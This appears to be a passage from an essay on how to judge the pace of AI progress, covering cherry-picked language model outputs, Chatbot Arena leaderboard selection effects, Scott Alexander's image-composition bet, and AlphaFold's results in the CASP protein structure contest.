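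Settings can also make a model look less capable than it is. A parameter called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. If that leads to a wrong answer, every repetition will give the same one, and a critic may take ten failures in a row as strong evidence that the model can't do the task. According to the reply in the forum discussion, some of the failures circulating at the time arose this way, although generating several varied answers and ranking them could find the right one nearly every time.

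The rule needs two qualifications. The first is that a success proves little if guessing could have produced it. One GPT-3 user could not get the model to work out how many cookies there are on four plates with two on each. Another user presented the problem as a numbered textbook exercise and got eight. The first user then tried about twenty times before getting an eight, and most of the answers were four. The problem has so few plausible answers that one eight in twenty tries could easily be luck.

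Repeated failures can also add up to good evidence that a model lacks an ability, though never to proof. Suppose a reasonable first prompt fails half the time when the model has the ability and always fails when it does not. One failure then halves the odds that the ability is present, and ten failures with independently chosen prompts would divide them by about a thousand. Real prompts often share a flaw, which makes ten failures weaker evidence than this, but a critic who has varied the wording and settings still has much better evidence than one who has found a single bad reply. Nost recommends also training the model on the task, so that success no longer depends on inferring the task from a prompt. A model that still fails after that probably lacks the ability.

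### The critics' case, and how their examples aged

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote that GPT-2 understood what it was talking about no better than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. He gave examples of GPT-2 losing track of short sequences of events. When GPT-3, the next generation of the model, came out, a user of the LessWrong forum tried the same examples on it and reported that it handled all of them well. A more thorough repeat of the test gave the same result.

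In the same user's transcript, GPT-3 also made a mistake. When asked how many cookies are on three plates with one cookie on each, it answered eight. It then wrote the questioner's next line itself, correcting the answer to three. This supports Branwen, since the model could produce the right answer, but it equally supports not trusting the model to count.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and Marcus's frequent co-author, is concerned with reliability. Another LessWrong user had claimed that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense if prompted to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", gave the model three worked examples, and wrote questions that were odd but meaningful. He published every question he ran with this prompt.

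GPT-3 labeled as nonsense a question about whether there are as many muses as planets, although the question has an answer (there are nine muses and eight planets). Its response to many easy questions was that it did not know. When it did give an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it did better than chance on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable". When he tried some of the questions with the original wording, the model gave wrong answers where it had previously responded that it did not know.

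Branwen's rule does not refute this, because Davis was not claiming that the model lacked the knowledge. A different prompt might have produced better answers, but someone who relies on the model has to choose the prompt before knowing the answer. Davis also printed all his questions, so readers knew how many he had tried. Neither the *Guardian* nor most of GPT-3's other critics had provided that total. But his result describes one model at one date, and what happened to Marcus's examples is a reason not to assume that the next model will perform the same way.

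### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, seems to solve these problems because developers choose neither the prompts nor the winners. Any visitor can enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts millions of votes into a score for each system.

Companies could still choose which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers who led the study work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

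Researchers dispute how much a company gains from this. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best variant, and a technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, summarises their result as a gain of 100 points after 20 private tests. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation only draws scores from a bell curve and takes the highest, so the assumed width of the curve determines the answer. In the rebuttal's own simulation, which used identical copies of one model, the differences were negligible after 50 variants.

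Both results can be right, because they concern different situations. Identical copies get different scores only because of chance in the voting. After 2,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation from chance is about 8 points, so the best of 20 copies would score about 15 points too high. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 53, which is possible only if voters like some variants more than others. Meta's 27 variants probably did differ, since it had little reason to test identical copies.

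Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that any developer may test several variants and that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes correct for luck, since a lucky variant's score will fall back to its true level. The rest of the gain remains, and Arena sees no harm in that. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing helps models to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

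Arena may be right for people who want to chat with the model, but testing more variants can raise the top score even if the models have not become more capable in other respects, which is a problem for anyone measuring progress. The developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address companies' incentive to test more variants. He added that the unpublished scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing.

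An experiment by Singh and colleagues indicates how much preparing for a particular test can raise a score. They trained models on varying amounts of data from the Arena and measured how often those models won on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A better prompt brings out what a model can already do, but extra training may also add new abilities, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which has happened. Access to Arena data was very unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

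### What the samples indicated about pace

The GPT-2 announcement did contain some evidence about speed, in a table of test scores that appeared well after the unicorn story. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent. The previous record was 63.7, and people score above 92. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 raised the record from 59.2 to 63.2, while people score above 95. GPT-2 had no special training for these tests. The table didn't date the earlier records, so readers would have had to look up the dates to calculate a rate of progress, but the announcement gave no earlier result to compare with the unicorn story.

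OpenAI also explained how it got the improvement. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of its previous model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and trained on more than ten times the data. The company expected further gains from more of both. A forecaster could have treated this as a prediction and checked it against the next model.

The most direct comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a single creative task comes from Branwen, who generated poems with both. He read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth keeping, even after giving the model extra training on poetry. With GPT-3 and a well-adjusted prompt, he read three to five. That is at least a tenfold improvement between models that OpenAI announced fifteen months apart. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and Branwen was an enthusiastic judge who knew which model he was reading.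 It is still better evidence about pace than the unicorn story or the *Guardian* essay, because he measured the same thing for both models and reported how many poems he read for each one worth keeping.

Nost identified a subtler difficulty in comparing generations through prompts. A model has to work out what the task is and then do it, and larger models are better at both. If a small model recognises the task 40 per cent of the time and can then do it half the time, it scores 20 per cent. A larger model that recognises the task 80 per cent of the time and can then do it 60 per cent of the time scores 48 per cent. The score has more than doubled, but the ability to do the task once it is recognised has risen by only a fifth. Prompting can therefore exaggerate how fast an ability is growing, even when it understates the ability of each model.

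In 2021 nost used this and similar arguments to predict that larger language models would be highly useful but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would achieve little. By November of that year nost no longer fully endorsed everything in the draft. The warnings about measurement have held up, but later models' work in mathematics has shown that the forecast about reasoning was wrong. Developers had by then added new training methods as well as increasing the models' size, so the failure doesn't settle what size alone would have achieved. But anyone who used the forecast to judge the pace of the whole field would have expected far too little progress.

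## Image generation: a three-year bet on five prompts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader who goes by Vitor bet $100 on whether an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five odd scenes by June 2025. The bet had a specific task and a date, so it was easier to score than a prediction that AI models will never be "smart," which has neither.

### Quick repair or deep obstacle

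OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, most of the shapes and colours appeared, but not where he had asked. A request for a stained-glass woman with a raven on her shoulder produced, among other things, a creature half human and half raven. The missing ability is *compositionality*, which Marcus describes in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* as roughly a matter of understanding or constructing wholes in terms of their parts.

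Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of these problems, and expected a few months of research to fix them. Vitor thought they were fundamental. He believed that such programs had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

Alexander argued mainly from precedent. In *My Bet*, he describes giving a newer version of GPT-3 questions that Marcus had published as failures of earlier language models. The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had missed and, by his marking, four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had missed. This is fair evidence that particular failures tend not to last, but it makes progress look somewhat better than it was, because the list contained only questions that earlier models had failed. Alexander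 accepted that Marcus might still be right about some deeper limit.

There was also a technical reason to expect a quick fix. According to Gwern Branwen, OpenAI had trained DALL-E 2's handling of text on short image captions instead of starting from a real language model, and known techniques could probably fix its problems. A commenter on an essay by Marcus (2022) explained why this mattered. DALL-E learned by matching captions to pictures, which a program can usually do while ignoring the order of the words. Google's rival system, Imagen, used a language model that had learned from ordinary prose, where it matters who is doing what to whom.

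### The terms

The five scenes were:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

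On 1 June 2025, Alexander and Vitor would give each prompt ten times to the best model they could access, which Alexander would choose. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Branwen would judge if they disagreed. He was an odd choice because he already agreed with Alexander on the technical question, but Vitor conceded without a dispute.

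In a later comment under the same essay, Vitor defended the bet as a way for people to state their intuitions in a falsifiable form and to make it harder to change the standard afterwards. He also thought the terms were too generous to Alexander, because counting only the best image made the AI's job "too easy". He wrote that he had realised this shortly after agreeing to them.

He was right about that. Ten tries at a success rate of 6.7 per cent give an even chance of at least one success, as with GPT-2's unicorn story. If the prompts are equally hard and the tries independent, a model that gets fourteen images in fifteen wrong therefore has an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning Alexander $100. With one image per prompt, it would win about once in 370 bets.

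Each scene has about five details to get right, counting the style. The table shows what would follow for the whole image and for the bet if a model got each detail right independently of the others.

| Chance of each detail being right | Chance of the whole image being right | Chance of winning with ten images per prompt | Chance of winning with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 13% | 0.03% |
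| 60% | 8% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 17% | 97% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% | 92% |

A model whose chance of getting each detail right rises from 50 to 70 per cent goes from probably losing the bet to almost certainly winning it, even though most of its images are still wrong. An all-or-nothing score can make a moderate improvement look much larger than it is. The ten-image rule was a reasonable test of whether a model could ever draw such scenes, but it was a poor measure of how reliably the model could draw them.

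### Three years of marking

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Parti, another Google model, had passed two prompts and got a third right on its eleventh image, one past the limit. Stable Diffusion had passed none. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He was lenient about a robot that didn't look much like a farmer because the original bet had not asked for a robot farmer.

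Alexander's readers protested. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate the output of AI systems, then had ten of them judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best image of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge credited Imagen with one of the five prompts, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

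Surge also asked twenty raters to compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E's. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two, sometimes narrowly, a much smaller difference than Alexander's score of three to nil. Even three to nil would have been weak evidence about speed, because Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, a month before the bet, and Alexander himself remarked that models had probably reached this level before he made it. At most, that score would have shown that he and Vitor had underestimated what already existed. Alexander still presented the result as a sign that AI progress was faster than expected.

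Chen's team tried again in January 2024, with five raters. By Surge AI's count, DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two. It failed on all ten images for each of the other three prompts, although two of the astronaut images came close. Midjourney, a competing image generator, got none of its fifty images right.

DALL-E 3 drew 11 correct images out of 50, or 22 per cent. A model with that success rate on every prompt would win the bet more than 99 times in 100. DALL-E 3 lost because the prompts were far from equally difficult, and nine of its eleven correct images were for a single prompt, the one with the cat. A commenter on Alexander's later victory post reckoned that a hit rate of 6 per cent, or three images in fifty, would be enough to win, but that is true only if each of the three is for a different prompt.

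Alexander judged the next attempt himself, in December 2024, and gave Imagen 3 a score of three out of five. The bell was finally on the llama's tail, but the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score, so he let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025, a reader gave the prompts to ChatGPT 4o. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that all five pictures were right on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to attribute the basketball's colour to a yellow tint over the whole picture.

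| When tested | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 claimed, 1 granted | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen agreeing |

In parts of this table, the score depends as much on the judge as on the model. Alexander's original marks rise from zero to three in three months and are still there more than two years later, which looks like a burst of progress followed by a long stall. Surge's marks rise from one to two in sixteen months. In 2025 Alexander agreed that the stricter judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which got some scenes right by coincidence. A rate of progress is better calculated from one judge's marks, though neither judge marked every model.

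The last row, in which 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, gives more information than the bet required. A model that is right 6.7 per cent of the time would do this about once in 740,000 attempts, and a model that is right half the time would do it once in 32. So 4o was probably right more often than not on scenes like these. One good image in ten on three of the five prompts would have been enough to win the bet.

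### Too early and too late

The argument over Imagen gave forecasters a question with an unusually clear answer. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet in 2023, with Chen as judge. The 85 people who made forecasts on the site put the chance at 90 per cent, but the question resolved No. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price was 62 per cent while traders waited for Chen's verdict.

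A 90 per cent forecast should fail one time in ten, so one miss doesn't show that the forecasters were careless. *Who Predicted 2023?* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Metaculus did better overall than nearly every entrant in that year's contest. The 62 per cent is strange, because the year was over and the traders could run the prompts themselves. Much of their uncertainty was about how strictly Chen would mark.

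The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had bet on No early in 2023 for that reason. He reviews the trade in *2023 prediction evaluations*, where he advises, "Always know your judge". He agreed with Chen that Imagen had not won, because it put the raven on a head instead of a shoulder. But he thought Chen was in effect asking whether people could work out the prompt from the picture, which is a harder test than whether the picture matches the prompt. When Mowshowitz tried DALL-E 3, with two images per prompt, he found one clear pass, one borderline case, and one failure that more tries might have fixed.

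The people who expected a win in 2023 were too early by a year or a year and a half, depending on whether Alexander's grading of Imagen 3 counts. Vitor expected progress to be slower than it was. Alexander's own forecast was also too early, but he won the $100 because the bet's deadline allowed much more time. He had expected a few months of research to solve the problems, and in *My Bet* he predicted that a bigger but basically similar DALL-E 3 would solve all of them in a year or two. DALL-E 3 arrived roughly on schedule but passed only two of the five prompts.

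### Whether five prompts are enough

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that image models had improved. He objected to the opening line of the victory post, in which Alexander said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". The five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years. Marcus argued that models can memorise and that developers can add training data to patch any known problem, so success on those five would not necessarily carry over to others.

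He then asked 4o for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed on four consecutive attempts. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in under an hour.

Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that his post had already dealt with everything except contamination. On contamination, he said that 4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. For example, one reader had got it to draw an altered version of the coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. Marcus himself had supplied a similar prompt, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which 4o drew correctly.

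Alexander has the stronger argument about contamination. Marcus pointed out that 4o did well on the old prompts and worse on new ones, but his new ones were also much harder, with five figures and something unusual about each. A fair check needs fresh prompts of the same difficulty, and the few that people tried mostly worked, though these trials were informal. Another commenter suggested that it would have been better for the bet to require the winning model to pass some comparable prompts that nobody had seen before.

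Marcus is right about the word "master", and Alexander's own post contains the evidence. He had asked 4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth, and a newspaper announcing that he had won his bet. The picture was not quite right. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold all of it in mind, and he expected that a model that could draw a bit, check the prompt and continue would do better. He admitted that he couldn't prove it. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. If each detail comes out right 95 per cent of the time, a scene with five details is correct 77 per cent of the time and a scene with twenty only 36 per cent, so a model that makes even occasional errors will fail if the prompt is long enough.

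Because the terms were fixed, neither man could dispute who had won, but the claims made around the bet still changed. In the summer of 2022, Marcus offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis would find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he agreed that they would. He said he was claiming only that certain minor problems with DALL-E would soon go away, but by 2025 he was writing about mastery. He had also departed from the bet's terms. Vitor complained that Alexander had changed the prompts to suit the models and had announced and retracted a victory, all without consulting him, and Alexander apologised.

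The sceptics' standard moved too. Vitor had said that scenes like the raven in the library needed something close to human-level AI, and a model then drew them without anyone claiming that it was human-level. Marcus was more consistent. He has insisted since 2022 that the general ability matters, not success on any particular prompt. But models can improve a great deal and still fail in ways that are easy to find, because the person looking can make the prompts harder. He now predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This would be a proper test if he also specified how long the search may take and how complicated the prompts may be.

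### Larger tests

Benchmarks with hundreds of prompts avoid some of these problems. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The best score was 0.61 when it came out in 2023, and recent models reach about 0.90. Errors by the automatic marker may account for much of the remaining gap. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making image models follow such prompts more closely, GPT-5.5 checked 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. It didn't check the passes, so we don't know how many of those were wrong, but with this many marking errors GenEval can no longer separate the best models.

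Image models still have some trouble with composition. *SANEval* (2026), another benchmark, describes them as struggling to give several objects the right attributes and to place them correctly. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) assembled 801 of the hardest prompts they could devise. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, which models usually get wrong even when the light on the water looks good. Others go well beyond composition, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a molecule drawn from its chemical notation.

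The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on 23.9 per cent of the tasks that the automatic marker could score. That figure means little on its own because Hu and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 on their test but 74.6 on GenExam, a benchmark of pictures for school and university subjects that also has a strict pass mark. A forecaster who cited only one of these scores could make the same model seem nearly hopeless or fairly competent.

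Scores for successive models on the same test are more useful. On GenOlympiad, OpenAI's image models rose from 5.2 (GPT-Image-1, 2025) to 6.0, then 10.2, then 14.9 (GPT-Image-2.5, 2026). GenEval would have shown little of this improvement because its best scores were already near the maximum. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, showed no such steady rise, so the pace depends on which models a forecaster follows.

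Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to Alexander's original guess about a better language model. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite each prompt before giving it to an unchanged GPT-Image-2.5, and the overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The biggest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, was on tasks that require working something out before drawing, as with the dice. The score on tasks that test written text within the picture rose from 30.4 to 62.2. A different rewriting program made almost no difference overall, so the result depends on which language model does the rewriting. Even GPT-5.6 Sol didn't help with spatial and 3D reasoning, where the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

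## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold in a blind contest

Alexander's bet used five prompts that were public for three years, and the score depended on who judged the pictures. Biologists who predict protein shapes have a contest that avoids both problems. It has run since 1994, so its records also show how well the field was doing before and after its most famous AI result.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from an organism's genes, but finding the shape is much slower. The classic method is to purify the protein, crystallize it, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays, which can take years and may fail. Because the sequence determines the shape, a program should in principle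 be able to predict the shape from the sequence, and researchers spent half a century trying to write one.

In the early 1990s, many researchers thought they were getting close to solving protein structure prediction. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recalls that the new methods of the time did not live up to their reputation. Some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structure they were predicting. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out how good the methods were. CASP is a *blind test*, a test in which no entrant knows the correct answers when they submit. Nearly everyone did badly in the first round, and after the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be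 guaranteed".

### How the contest works

Every two years, laboratories that have solved a protein structure but not published it, or expect to solve one soon, give the protein's sequence to CASP's organisers. The organisers release the sequences, and entrants send back predicted structures. Automatic servers get 72 hours and other groups about three weeks. Independent assessors, who know the entrants only by number, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Ninety-eight research groups sent in more than 57,000 predictions for the 2018 round, CASP13 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

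The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent of its atoms within these distances would score 77.5. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues equate a score of 20 with a random guess and 50 with the right overall fold. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

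Developers in CASP do not choose the problems or score their own answers, and they cannot train their programs on the target structures, which are unpublished. The assessors know how many targets there were, so they can report the share that a program predicted well. These conditions remove most of the selection effects that made the GPT-2 samples and the DALL-E pictures hard to interpret.

Some selection remains, because the targets come from laboratories that volunteer them. According to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, 56 laboratories suggested 103 structures for the 2024 round. Proteins that no laboratory can handle, or that none finds interesting, are left out. The organisers also prefer difficult proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a recently solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets, so CASP scores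 probably understate how well a program does on ordinary proteins.

CASP results still involve best-of-n selection in two ways. First, entrants may submit several models of each target, and the ranking can depend on which ones count. In the 2018 category for proteins with known relatives, DeepMind's AlphaFold came fourth on each group's first-choice model and first on the best of five, according to DeepMind's own paper (Senior and colleagues, 2020). Second, CASP's chart of progress uses the best model anyone submitted for each target, so it could rise simply because more groups had entered. Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked this by averaging the six best groups on each target, and found that the 2018 improvement remained, though it was slightly less pronounced.

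### Nearly two rounds of progress in one

AlphaFold entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Like its main rivals, it used evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. Earlier programs used this to predict which pairs of amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold's neural network instead estimated the probability of each possible distance between every pair, and the program then adjusted the whole chain to fit those estimates as closely as possible.

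AlphaFold won the free modelling category, which covers proteins with no recognisable relative of known structure. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard who had entered his own program, worked out how unusual the result was, first in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), and then in a peer-reviewed letter, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019). In the letter, he calculated the mean GDT_TS of the top groups in free modelling at each round. The mean had been almost flat for ten years and had then risen between CASP10 in 2012 and CASP12 in 2016. He used the average gain per round over those four years as his unit of progress.

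The runner-up in 2018, Yang Zhang's group, improved on the previous best by almost exactly one unit. AlphaFold improved on that same previous best by about 1.8 units, according to the blog post's figure. Since one unit is a two-year round of progress at the recent pace, AlphaFold made about 3.6 years of progress and led the rest of the field by a little more than a year and a half.

The blog post also suggests where the second unit came from. A group led by Jinbo Xu had predicted distances but used a simple program to fold the chain. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but gave it only contacts. The groups were competitors and worked largely in secret, so nobody had combined the two advances. AlphaFold got the benefit of both by a different method. AlQuraishi thought the field might have reached the same point one round later without DeepMind, though he called this highly speculative.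 If he was right, much of the leap came from progress the field was already making.

Other measurements also indicate that the whole field was improving. For many years, only a little over 20 per cent of the contacts that programs predicted were correct. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best group reached 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018, with several groups close behind. Anyone following that figure in 2016 had a reason to expect better structures soon. *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), the assessors' report on the hard targets, describes good models from many groups.

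AlQuraishi told readers to take his unit with "a mountainful of salt", because it depends on a very short stretch of history. He notes that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large as AlphaFold's. If the two gains in the baseline average 1 unit and the second was about 1.8 units, the first must have been about 0.2. AlphaFold's gain was therefore nearly twice the recent average but about the same as the previous round's. Progress would have looked many times faster than normal if he had measured it against the flat decade.

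The earlier gain produced few headlines, if any. AlQuraishi considered it arguably the harder of the two because it started from a lower level, and he was certain that an academic group with AlphaFold's result would not have received the same coverage. A forecaster who relied on the news would have missed the first of two equal steps and treated the second as a sudden jump.

He also worried that target difficulty varies between rounds, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues found very small differences in the average difficulty of free-modelling targets over the three latest rounds. The score itself was a more serious limit. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves every distance cutoff, to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 20 per cent of the atoms in the earlier example were within half an ångström, a prediction that scores 77.5 on GDT_TS would score only 57.5 on GDT_HA. AlphaFold's progress was also visible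 on GDT_HA, but its scores there were much further from perfect.

Both scores average over the whole protein, but a drug designer may care most about a small pocket where a drug would attach. In a protein of 300 amino acids, misplacing ten of them lowers either score by at most about three points.

The official rankings are even less suited to measuring speed. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold a total of 52.8 in free modelling, against 36.6 for the next group. These are sums of z-scores, which measure how far an entrant is above that year's average. If every group had improved by the same amount, the z-scores would have stayed the same.

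### The projection and what happened

AlQuraishi then extrapolated the trend with AlphaFold included. If it continued, the mean might reach about 85 in two more rounds, and people could reasonably say that predicting a protein's overall shape was a solved problem. In the letter, he allowed about five years for this. He saw no real reason to believe that the trend would hold without new ideas, and he suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic. DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, and its engineering might not add as much again.

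At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. AlQuraishi's second post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), reports that AlphaFold 2 produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. The organisers had found the targets harder than those in the previous few rounds, so easier targets can't explain the result.

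AlphaFold 2's score of 92.4 is a median over all targets, while AlQuraishi had projected a mean for the difficult ones, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But Lupas and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next-best models scored below 60. AlphaFold 2 had reached roughly the level AlQuraishi projected for 2022 two years early.

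His forecast of fine detail was much less accurate. When some readers quoted his 2018 post as a successful prediction, he replied that it wasn't one. He had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. Even when he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80. He had also expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2's was 1.6 in 2020. The next-best group was about where he had thought the field would be, so his trend line was a good forecast for every group except DeepMind.

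A cruder method would have given a better forecast. According to Lupas and colleagues, the best models' scores on hard targets rose from around 40 in 2016 to over 60 in 2018. Someone who assumed the same gain again would have forecast a little over 80 for 2020, which is close to what happened. But the same rule gives a perfect 100 for 2022. It also succeeded by luck, because AlphaFold 2 was a new design, and a forecaster could not have known from the 2018 scores that it would work so well. The first version reduced the related sequences to summary statistics and estimated distances from those. The second processed the sequences themselves and repeatedly adjusted how much weight to give each one, and its developers trained all its stages together to produce an accurate final structure.

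AlQuraishi's warning about a one-time entry was reasonable, but the same team made a bigger leap on its second attempt. In 2018 the team had already beaten the trend by 0.8 of a round, which was evidence that the trend did not reliably predict the best system's performance. Forecasters at that point should have kept their central forecast near his line, but given much more probability to results far above it and some to a stall.

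### Ruling out a trick

The assessors were suspicious at first. In August 2020, after seeing predictions from an anonymous entrant, group 427, assessor Nick Grishin remarked that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Blinding does not fully rule out cheating, because someone in a laboratory always knows the structure of a solved target.

Lupas and his colleagues had failed for almost ten years to work out the structure of a membrane protein from their X-ray data. Molecular replacement can solve such data, but it needs a starting model that is already nearly right. They entered the protein in the contest, where nobody knew its structure. AlphaFold 2's model scored around 80 and could readily be used to solve the structure, while the next-best groups' models scored around 55 and were too inaccurate to be good starting points. This is stronger evidence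 than a high score on a known structure, because the prediction had to work on data that its makers had never seen.

At this level of accuracy, the experimental structures used to score predictions are sometimes wrong. *CASP14*, the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's account of the conference, reports that a laboratory found a mistake in its own structure after comparing it with AlphaFold 2's prediction. The account first described a long loop in a coronavirus protein as a failed prediction, then added that a newer experimental structure looked much more like the prediction. Scores in the high nineties are therefore weak evidence of which program is better, and the benchmark was close to *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score too high for it to distinguish them.

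### What "solved" covered

CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlQuraishi agreed, with conditions. He estimated that AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90 per cent of the time, if it had a list of related sequences. He listed other problems that people also call protein folding, including the structure of complexes made of several chains, the different shapes one protein can take, and the path by which a chain folds.

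He thought everything on his list had become a matter of engineering, except the folding path and possibly the alternative shapes. By this he meant that experts now knew which pieces they needed, although assembling them might take more work than everything done so far. Lupas and colleagues were more cautious, describing AlphaFold 2 as a first step towards predicting how proteins move and recognise their partners.

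The next round seemed to confirm AlQuraishi's view. CASP (2026) reports a large increase in the accuracy of predicted complexes at CASP15 in 2022, mainly from AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. Two years later the organisers saw signs of a "performance plateau".

Predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve in 2024. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that entrants had not missed the fold of any target, though they still had trouble with irregular regions and with chains that change shape when they bind to others. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy, a moderate improvement on 2022, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

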